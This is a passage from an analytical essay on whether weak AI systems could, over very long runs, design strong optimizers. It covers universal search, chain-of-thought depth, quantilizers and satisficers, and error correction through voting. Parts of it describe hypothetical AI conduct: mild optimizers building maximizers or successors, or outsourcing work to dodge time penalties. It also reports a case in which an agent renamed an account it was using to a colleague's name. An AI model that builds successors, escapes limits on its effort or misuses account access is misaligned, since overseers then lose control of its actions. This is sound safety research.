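Achille and Soatto consider problems that already have a good verifier. A program has to pass a set of tests, a proof has to satisfy a proof checker, or a protein has to fold into a shape with low energy. They leave aside the case where the system must also learn how to score solutions. A search for a strong optimizer at the general level would have to learn this too, unless "better than its designer at most things" could be replaced with a test that a machine can run.

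The test would have to be very demanding. Suppose it consists of 20 yes-or-no questions. A program that guesses passes about once in a million times, so a search through 2^60 programs would turn up around a trillion lucky passes. A hundred questions would rule out most guessing, but a program can store the hundred answers in little more than 100 bits. A real optimizer is probably much longer, and universal search favours short programs, so it would stop at the program that stores the answers and never reach the optimizer. The designer could prevent this by generating new questions for every candidate.

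The test must also be quick, since the bound includes the time to check each output. If the test is running a company for a year, each candidate takes a year to check.

New problems with checkable answers, such as factoring numbers or proving theorems, meet both requirements. A search using them could find an optimizer that is strong at the task-family level. No theorem establishes whether such an optimizer would also be good at tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly.

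Hutter mentions one design for a general agent that does not require the designer to invent a test of this kind. His earlier algorithm AIξ^*tl* acts in an unknown environment and outperforms every other agent limited to time *t* and memory *l*. Its computation time is still exponential in *l*, of the order of *t* × 2^*l*.

### Why some of the steps have to be serial

Universal search accounts for how long the winning program runs, but not its internal structure. For some problems, every program that runs in a reasonable time needs many sequential steps, which affects what a language model can do without a chain of thought.

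Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input makes each layer wider but adds no layers. Theorists compare this structure with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in order. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains that under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

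A chain of thought removes this limit, since the model reads each token it has written before it writes the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain adds, depending on its length:

| Length of chain for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and probably not whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points |
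| About *n* | Also the behaviour of any finite-state machine, a device like a turnstile that moves between a fixed set of states |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps no greater than some power of *n* |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with very low numerical precision can use *T* steps of chain of thought to solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly raised accuracy on tasks that are hard to parallelize, including repeated squaring, the operation in Rivest's puzzle, especially for models with few layers.

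The proofs typically show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. In place of a tape, the transformer uses its own output, which is a full record of what the machine has done. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the transformer recovers the symbol it needs. It adds up all the past movements to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. If the output can be as long as necessary, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine this way.

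These results show what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training finds that setting or that a particular weak model has it. Even a model whose weights make it a perfect Turing machine would need a program to run, and finding that program would again take bits of information. A chain of thought therefore gives a model the depth to carry out a long method it already has, but no skill at choosing one. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be impractical.

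### Deep problems and long chains

Liu and colleagues base their Serial Scaling Hypothesis on their distinction between wide and deep problems. It holds that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems develop, needs more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They define a problem as inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only like a power of log *n*. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which eight simple rules determine each row of on-or-off cells from the row before. Nobody knows a way to find the state of a cell a million rows down that is much faster than working through the rows in order. Colliding billiard balls are another example, because a suitable arrangement of balls can carry out any computation.

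A system can also run for many steps without gaining serial power. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, refine random noise into an output over hundreds or thousands of passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if a single pass stays within TC⁰, the whole process does too, even with infinitely many passes. A long run adds serial power only if later steps build on earlier results in a way that a shallow circuit can't imitate.

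The hypothesis has two acknowledged limits. First, it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method may still handle most of the cases that come up in practice or give a good enough approximation. Second, for problems that take exponential time, the total amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial. Guessing the design of an optimizer with no useful knowledge is such a problem.

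*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies how many short chains of thought it would take to replace a long one. It uses a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The solver receives a list of the lines, a starting point *s* and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination is connected to *s*, given that exactly one is.

The paper's first theorem compares one chain of polynomial length with a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length. The long chain solves every case because it can explore the graph step by step. The vote is hardly better than a coin toss on the hardest cases, because adding a shallow computation like vote counting to the short chains still gives a TC⁰ circuit. The theorem assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) working memory. Under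 that assumption, the number of short chains must grow faster than any power of *n*, though not necessarily exponentially, for the vote to do much better than chance on those cases.

The exponential result uses a simplified model of reasoning, in which a solver starts at *s* and at each step may ask for the neighbours of a point it has already seen. The graph is a chain of *d* junctions, and at each junction a short route of length *l* and a long route of length 2*l* both lead to the next one. The wrong destination is at the end of a separate, identical chain. The solver can't tell the routes apart in advance, so on average it spends 1.5*l* steps per junction. With somewhat more than 2*ld* steps, it almost always reaches the destination. With somewhat fewer than 1.5*ld*, it has to pick the short route at well over half the junctions, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as *d* grows.

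With 1,000 junctions, the formulas give a run of 2.2*ld* steps at least a 99.3 percent chance of being right, and a run of 1.35*ld* steps at most a 50.06 percent chance. A majority vote would need at least about 150,000 of the shorter runs to be right two times out of three. With 2,000 junctions, it would need about half a trillion. A verifier that recognises a completed path might reduce the 150,000 to several hundred, but the number would still grow exponentially with *d*.

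Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers are as restricted as the solver in this theoretical model, though small transformers they trained on similar graphs behaved much as the theoretical model predicts. A long chain also wasn't enough by itself. Transformers trained only on examples of direct paths stopped improving when they got more tokens, apparently because they had never learned to recover from a wrong turn.

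### The limit set by memory

Like Vinge's tape loop, a closed, deterministic system with *S* bits of memory must start to repeat itself within 2^*S* steps. For a language model, this limit is too large to matter in any real run. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention context windows of 256,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a window holds about 4 million bits, so a deterministic model that reads only its last 256,000 tokens could write for 2^4,000,000 steps before it had to repeat.

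The model's memory is a much tighter limit. After running for ten thousand years, the model can use only its last 190,000 words or so, and any result not in them is lost. Most language models choose their words partly at random, which can break an exact cycle but doesn't enlarge the memory.

The theorems about chains of thought avoid this limit by assuming that the model can read everything it has written. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a chain of *t* tokens can do no more than a machine with about *t* cells of memory (plus a small term for the input), so the chain provides both memory and working time. They also show that, for an input of *n* tokens, a chain of about *n*² tokens is enough to determine whether one point in a directed graph leads to another. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is around a million tokens, or four times the context window. Once the chain outgrows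 the window, the guarantee no longer applies, and the model is only a very large finite-state machine.

External storage restores the guarantee in principle, because an agent that can write files and read them back resembles a Turing machine with the disk as its tape. Achille and Soatto similarly argue that a model with a finite context can't keep up with a world that always contains more facts to learn, while an agent with external memory can. In the proofs, however, the transformer always finds the right entry in its record. A real agent needs skill to decide what to write down and to find it later among thousands of files.

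Blind search needs very little memory. To go through all programs of 100 bits, a computer needs a 100-bit counter and some space to run each candidate. A system needs more memory to learn from its failures, which could also let it avoid the full exponential running time.

### Possible and affordable

A recent result shows that an algorithm can be faster in theory but not in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely held assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short logical conditions. It held that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose time grows more slowly than that. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*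 reports that the proof checker Lean verified the argument for a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

The theorems on serial depth also rest on unproved assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. If it did, no such problem would be inherently serial.

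In 2002, Hutter asked whether the search for methods that are fastest on very large inputs tends to produce ones that are slow on inputs of practical size. His examples suggested that it does. One was a fast method for multiplying matrices that people didn't use because the ordinary method was quicker at every size they needed. However, he also reported that researchers had applied Levin search to some rather difficult machine learning problems. Such applications depend on a programming language in which plausible solutions are short, and choosing that language requires knowledge of the problem.

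The exponential factor can't serve as a safety guarantee either, because it is the most that universal search can need, and a system with some insight may need far less. A guarantee would require proving a lower bound on the time a given weak system needs to design a strong optimizer, and lower bounds are among the hardest things to prove in computer science. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a possible new one, which two researchers noticed in a long OpenAI preprint of November 2026. By their analysis, the proof shows that a circuit needs at least *n* × (log *n*)^*a* logic gates, for some positive number *a*, to check a list of *n* items for duplicates. Computer checks don't yet fully cover this part of the preprint. Even this bound grows only slightly faster than *n*, and earlier bounds for comparable problems on unrestricted circuits were at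 best proportional to *n*. Developers therefore have to estimate from experiments how long a weak system would need.

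## How a long run weakens a mild optimizer's guarantee

If a weak system might eventually work out how to build a strong optimizer, developers need some assurance that it wouldn't choose to. Taylor et al. (2016) observe in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that many AI systems are mild only because they lack resources and capabilities, and that developers can rely on this less and less as systems improve. A quantilizer is mild because of how it chooses, and a theorem bounds the harm it can do. But the theorem covers only a single choice, and a long run usually involves many.

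### Satisficers and reflective stability

Armstrong considered a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of a pink car, painting the car passes, but so does an enormous project that raises the chance to 0.99999999. Taylor et al. point out that satisficing would work well if the system found easy plans before extreme ones, but nothing guarantees that order. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent certainty might first consider making as many as physically possible, find that this plan passes, and stop searching.

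Plans that change the system itself can pass in the same way. *Mild optimization* calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of choosing, and reflectively stable if it also rejects replacing it with a different one. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because both another satisficer and a maximizer would pass its threshold.

Preventing the system from rewriting its own code doesn't solve the problem, because it can still build optimizers outside itself. An agent that installs a thermostat has built a device that forces part of its surroundings towards a target, and there are many devices between a thermostat and a full successor. According to *Mild optimization*, designers could count on a satisficer to stay mild only if it did all its thinking with fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

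Limiting the system's effort doesn't solve the problem either, because building a hard optimizer may take little effort. *Mild optimization* compares this to a very capable person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes bounded effort. The article therefore argues that "construct a second AI that optimizes hard" should count as hard optimization, however easy it was. Long runs make an effort limit even less useful, because a year of engineering, which is impossible in an hour-long run, is a tiny part of a run of ten thousand years.

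A quantilizer is less likely to build a maximizer because the plans it chooses must be reasonably common under the base distribution as well as high-scoring. This makes quantilizers more stable than satisficers, but Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, warns that they aren't always reflectively stable and may still build a maximizer. His best guess at a remedy is to penalize policies that gain much more power than a quantilizer should.

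### The bound for a single choice

Jessica Taylor's theorem, which Carey restates, follows from the inequality *Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)*/*q*, where *D(a)* is the base probability of an action *a* and *Q(a)* is its probability under the quantilizer. The inequality holds because the quantilizer keeps actions whose base probabilities add up to *q*, then divides each probability by *q* so that they add up to 1.

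Now let *c(a)* be the harm that action *a* does, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under *D*.

The designers only need to know that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, not what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on what is assumed about harm. If the effects missing from the score can be very good as well as very bad, the base distribution may look harmless on average because large benefits cancel large harms. A quantilizer could then lose the benefits and keep the harms, and only plain imitation of the base distribution would still have a guarantee. These cases are harder to rule out for a long run because the side effects of ordinary actions have more time to grow.

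### Many choices in turn

Suppose an agent makes *n* choices and quantilizes each one, given what it has already done. Quantilizing can make each action up to 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a sequence can become up to (1/*q*)^*n* times as likely. The bound on expected harm grows by the same factor.

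With *q* = 0.1 and six choices, the factor is a million. In an engineering project with six stages, for example, an ordinary engineer picks one of the top-scoring tenth of options one time in ten at any given stage, and at all six stages once in a million projects. A quantilizer that chooses stage by stage does so in every project. If that combination, and no other, produces a dangerous machine, the quantilizer raises the probability of building one from one in a million to 1.

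Designers could keep the total factor at ten by making each choice milder, but then a long run becomes almost pure imitation:

| Number of choices | Largest factor if each choice keeps the best 10 percent | Share that each choice must keep for a total factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 percent |
| 6 | 1 million | 68 percent |
| 100 | 10^100 | 97.7 percent |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 99.8 percent |

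The factor doesn't compound if the choices are unrelated and each does separate harm. The harms then add up, so the total is still at most 1/*q* times the base total. But when an AI builds a successor, the harm comes from the combination of choices. Thousands of lines of code, each harmless alone, can together make a dangerous program.

Repeated choices add bits of selection much faster than blind search does. In universal search, doubling the run's length adds one bit to what the search can find. Each additional choice with *q* = 0.1 adds up to 3.3 bits, so six choices add up to about 20. The agent gets these bits only if its scores favour the right option at every step, much as a search speeds up when a verifier can confirm a design piece by piece.

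### Choosing a whole policy at the start

The compounding disappears if the agent quantilizes only once, over whole policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The agent ranks policies by expected score over the entire run, draws one from the best fraction *q*, and follows it to the end. The expected harm is then at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution over the same run, however long the run is. If developers let the agent draw a new policy every week, that factor can be multiplied by 1/*q* each week.

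Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score only roughly matched what the designer wanted. He treated whole policies as the actions and trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts. In all three tasks, they did better by the designer's true standard than systems trained to maximize the score. On a hopping robot, where the score rewarded leaning forward, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than a system that imitated all the human attempts. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all the attempts.

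These experiments also show that the method needs a lot of data. Carey and a volunteer recorded 3,835 attempts with the robot in about four hours, and the best 1 percent is only 38 attempts. Nobody can record thousands of human attempts at a project that takes centuries. In a reply to a reader, an author at the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

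Gillen considers it impractical to draw a whole sequence of actions at once, because an agent has to react to its surroundings and because this is a poor way to find a good plan. He suggests drawing the actions one at a time, with probabilities that together match the whole-policy quantilizer. After an unusual first action, the agent would have less freedom to pick an unusual second one. A commenter on his post objects that a policy can rarely be split up this way exactly. An approximate split could bring back the original problem, since actions that are each fairly likely can together form a very unlikely policy.

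### How skill and running time change the bound

Even if a quantilizer draws a policy only once, its guarantee is only as strong as its base distribution is safe. Let *b(t)* be the probability that the base behaviour produces a strong successor within *t* steps. The quantilizer's probability of producing one is then at most *b(t)*/*q*, which is no limit once *b(t)* reaches *q*.

A longer run weakens the guarantee only if the extra time raises *b(t)*. Suppose the base behaviour tries to build a strong successor in one run out of a hundred, and an hour-long attempt succeeds one time in a million. Then *b(t)* is one in 100 million, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most a one in 10 million chance of producing the successor. If ten thousand years of work would raise the success rate to one in two, the limit rises to 5 percent, although the quantilizer's rule hasn't changed. If the extra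 years don't raise the success rate, the limit stays at one in 10 million.

*b(t)* can rise even if the base behaviour learns nothing. If it has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success each day, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.04 percent over a year and 97 percent over ten thousand years. The probability stays low over a very long run only if later attempts fail for the same reasons as earlier ones.

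Taylor et al. see the choice of base distribution as the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from this distribution must be safe, and a random action from its top 1 percent must be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict more as tasks get longer and harder. A base distribution that sometimes solves a ten-year engineering problem is also more likely to contain ways of building a successor.

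If the agent quantilizes every step, even a tiny *b(t)* gives little formal protection. With *q* = 0.1, a base probability of 10^−30 gives no guarantee after thirty choices. Only a value of zero is safe, and a language model usually gives some probability to any text.

But the bound is only an upper limit, which the agent would reach only if its scores favoured the path to a strong successor at every step. An agent that can't tell which of two code changes would bring it closer to a strong successor gets almost no benefit from choosing between them. A system of limited skill may therefore be safe even when the theorem no longer guarantees it, but its developers are then relying on the argument from limited skill again.

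### Giving the agent a reason to stay random

A standard objection to agents that choose plans at random is that random choice can't give a higher expected score than taking the best plan. An agent that cares only about its expected score therefore has a reason to remove the random step if it can rewrite itself, and a long run gives it more opportunities to do so.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* replies that randomness is the best choice for an agent that distrusts its own scores in a particular way. The agent considers a set of possible scoring rules and prepares for the worst one, a kind of goal the post calls an infrafunction. Suppose the base distribution makes a thousand plans equally likely, and the agent believes its scores are wrong by 0.01 points on average but doesn't know where. In the worst case, all the error falls on one plan, which is then overrated by 10 points.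 An agent that takes the top plan could lose all 10 points, while one that draws at random from the best hundred has an expected loss of at most 0.1 points. An agent with this kind of doubt therefore has a reason to keep quantilizing, because it is the best response.

The post also proves that if an agent revises its infrafunction in a certain way as events unfold, switching to any other goal would never give a better result by the agent's original standard. The agent therefore has no incentive to turn itself into an ordinary maximizer.

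The post acknowledges that the revision has a drawback. The revision depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, because the agent needs to give less attention now to a scoring rule that does well in those situations. The number of such situations grows enormously over a long run.

The result also doesn't show that the agent is right about its errors. If plans drawn from the base distribution often build maximizers, and the scores for those plans are far too high, then the average error isn't small. The agent would keep quantilizing, but the guarantee would rest on a false assumption.

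### Charging for time

Another approach is to penalize long runs. The designers let the system choose its finishing time *T* and have it maximize *U(T)* − *λT*, where *U(T)* is its score at that time and *λ* is the penalty per hour. If the score is always between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per hour, running for more than 100 hours is never worthwhile. Raising the chance of a pink car from 0.999 to 0.9999 justifies only about five more minutes of running. Unlike a fixed deadline, the penalty doesn't require designers to know in advance how long a task should take.

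A time penalty shortens the run but doesn't make the system mild, because the system still looks for the plan with the highest value of *U(T)* − *λT*. If a powerful successor would finish the job sooner, the penalty gives the system a reason to build one. Counting only the system's own computing steps strengthens that reason, because it could hand the work to a successor whose steps aren't counted. Counting calendar time removes that advantage, but faster hardware can fit far more serial steps into the same 100 hours. The successor might also keep running after *T*, when nothing it does affects the score. To prevent this, the designers would have to define "finished" to mean that everything the system started has stopped, and there is no simple way to measure that.

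Taylor et al. suggest research into systems that don't modify themselves or outsource computation to the outside world. Designers might be able to adjust such a system's capabilities until it could achieve only good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start to maximize.

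## How errors accumulate over long runs and how they are corrected

Developers who rely on a system's limited skill for safety may be relying partly on its errors. A system that knows how to do every step of a large engineering project, but sometimes makes errors, will probably fail if the project is long enough. Developers lose this protection if the system can use extra time to find and undo its errors.

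In the simplest model, a system gets each step right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*^*n*. That chance falls to half at ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, its chance of completing a million steps is less than 1 in 10^434.

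*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. At 90 percent accuracy, a system's chance of success falls to half in under seven steps.

In this model, a longer run only gives the system more opportunities to fail. The model does not fit real agents when their error rate changes during the run or when something corrects their mistakes.

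### How success falls on longer tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to agents working on 170 software, security and reasoning tasks. Nobody can count the steps in such tasks, so he defined a task's length as the time a skilled human needs, which the research organisation METR had measured. He found that a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a fatal error in each human-minute of work, fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. On this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 50 percent falls to 25 percent. For an agent to succeed 80 percent of the time, the task must be about a third as long as its half-life, and for 99 percent, about one seventieth as long.

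Human results in METR's data didn't fit a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of time. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded about 6 percent of the time at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20 percent.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate for AI agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. If *h* is the half-success length, the curve gives a task of length *t* a success rate of

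0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The shape *k* describes how the hazard changes. It is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and every model's was significantly below 1. Three agents with the same half-success length but different shapes would perform like this:

| Length of the task | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
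|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the half-success length | 84 percent | 74 percent | 66 percent |
| Four times the half-success length | 6 percent | 20 percent | 31 percent |
| A hundred times the half-success length | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 45 |

The last row extends the formula far beyond the data, so it is not a forecast, but it shows how much the estimates depend on the shape of the curve. The uncertainty is also large at high success rates. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and METR's curve fits slightly better.

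Newer models improved almost entirely through a lower hazard at every task length, while *k* barely changed. The web version of the earlier essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), explains that halving the hazard throughout doubles the time horizon at every level of reliability. Newer agents therefore got further before failing, but their success rates still fell more steeply with task length than people's did.

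#### Whether runs get safer as they go on

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a falling average failure rate can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5 percent chance in each hour of an easy one, and half the tasks are hard. Among runs that haven't yet failed, the average failure rate is 27.5 percent in the first hour, 20.5 percent in the second and about 15 percent in the third. The agent's hourly chance of failing stayed the same on every task, but more runs failed early on the hard tasks, so most of the successes on long tasks were on easy ones.

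Comparing two runs of a one-hour task with one run of a comparable two-hour task gives better evidence of whether the hazard changes during a run. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in both short runs is as likely as succeeding in the long one, since both involve two hours of exposure. If the hazard falls during a run, the long run is more likely to succeed, because its second hour is safer than its first.

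Zhao made this comparison with METR's public records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on. The comparison also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues, which these data can't test. If longer tasks are harder per minute for an AI, that would also make the hazard appear to rise.

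Differences between tasks limit how much an agent gains by starting again. Zhao cites a finding by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. An agent that solves 20 percent of tasks of a given length therefore tends to solve the same ones each time, and retrying the others seldom helps.

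### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure how a language model's error rate changes during a run. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one of the words and has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

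Most of the models tested, from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would have fallen to 50 percent only after about 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion weights hardly had this problem. But accuracy fell in both small and large models as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They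 suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors will probably contain more of them.

When the Qwen3 models thought before answering, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training rewarded these models for completing tasks as well as for producing likely text. Another is that the record of earlier turns leaves out the reasoning, so the model works on each turn afresh.

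Thinking also let models complete more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions in a turn, while R1, a version of it trained to think, managed more than a hundred. GPT-5 scored highest, with 2,176 steps at 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. These scores are out of date because both models are several generations old, but the contrast between answering directly and thinking is still informative, and it agrees with the theorems on chains of thought.

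Errors can still cluster within a model's reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counted mistakes in reasoning traces where a model had to keep track of a changing state. The error rate was 8.9 percent right after a mistake and 3.1 percent after a correct step. Nobody planted these mistakes, so part of the difference may come from difficult passages that would have caused several errors anyway.

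#### Checking, forgetting and starting afresh

Sinha and colleagues tried to correct accumulated errors by telling models to check their previous total before each new addition. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context windows, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

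Repeated checking can make good work worse. Suppose each round of review fixes a wrong step with probability *r* and spoils a correct one with probability *b*. After many rounds, the share of correct steps settles at *r*/(*r* + *b*), wherever it started. If *r* is 30 percent and *b* is 1 percent, that share is 97 percent, so endless review would improve work that began 80 percent correct but degrade work that began 99 percent correct. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports that models correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to fix through this kind of self-correction. If so, running a stronger model for longer would leave the most important errors uncorrected.

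Hiding old mistakes worked better in the running-sum task, where models that saw only the most recent turns kept going for longer because they needed only the last total. It also matters how hard the information is to carry forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could maintain a written counter, adding one at each step, even though the running sum had failed. An agent that keeps simple, explicit records may therefore last much longer than one that has to transform its record at every step.

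But an agent's mistakes can also change its environment. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to contact a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to someone else. Deleting this episode from the agent's record would leave the account with the wrong name, and the agent would not know why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested this by restoring the environment separately from the record, and found that removing an error from the record did harm when the error remained in the environment.

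An agent that catches a mistake early often prevents several more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes by agents on long tasks. Of the 3,144 that agents made while carrying out an action, only 35 percent were new faults, and the rest followed from something that had gone wrong earlier.

### Voting on every step

Memory chips and data links regularly lose individual bits, but computers still work because error-correcting codes add redundancy and use it to repair the damage. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to language models. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest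 solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

MAKER uses a fresh call of the model for every move. The call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns one move and the resulting position. Because the call doesn't include the longer history, earlier mistakes can't influence it through self-conditioning. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other answer, then passes the winning position to the next step. It discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, since these are signs of confused reasoning.

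In the worst case for a given accuracy *p*, all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The right answer then wins a step with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*),

and the chance of completing *s* steps is this number to the power *s*. Suppose *p* is 0.99 and the task has a million steps. With *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about one step in 970,000, so the whole run succeeds about 36 percent of the time. With *k* = 4, the wrong answer wins about one step in 96 million, and the run succeeds about 99 percent of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be roughly 1 in 10^4365.

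This improvement costs only about four calls per step. Each additional vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so *k* grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Copies can also cast the votes in parallel, in which case the calendar time grows in proportion to the number of steps. A less accurate model can get the same reliability with more votes. For about 99 percent success over a million steps, the formula gives these costs:

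| Accuracy of a single vote | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 4 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 11 |
| 60 percent | 46 | 230 |
| 51 percent | About 460 | About 23,000 |

A moderate amount of extra computation can therefore make up for unreliable steps, unless accuracy is close to one half. Without correction, a failure rate of 10 percent per step would ruin any long run, but with voting the run takes only about eleven times as much computation. Developers have little reason to be reassured when a system fails long tasks through scattered errors.

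In the experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Its error rate was roughly one in a thousand, and with *k* = 3 it completed every move correctly. A few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The method depends on dividing the work into very small steps. If a call produces many moves, two calls agree only when the whole sequence matches, which becomes exponentially less likely as the sequence grows. At 99 percent accuracy per move, having each call produce a thousand moves would raise the total cost more than ten-thousandfold.

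Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually favourable task. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step has one correct answer in a fixed format, and a short program can solve the puzzle without mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and distinguish "execution", which they tested, from "insight", the ability to devise a plan. In a preliminary experiment, they also let agents decide by vote how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results.

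#### When outside checks replace votes

Many projects have something better than votes, such as a program's tests or a proof checker. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the theory of error-correcting codes to this case. In its model, each agent is responsible for one claim, such as a step in a proof, and each check covers a few claims. Agents and checks may fail to return a result, but they never certify a false claim.

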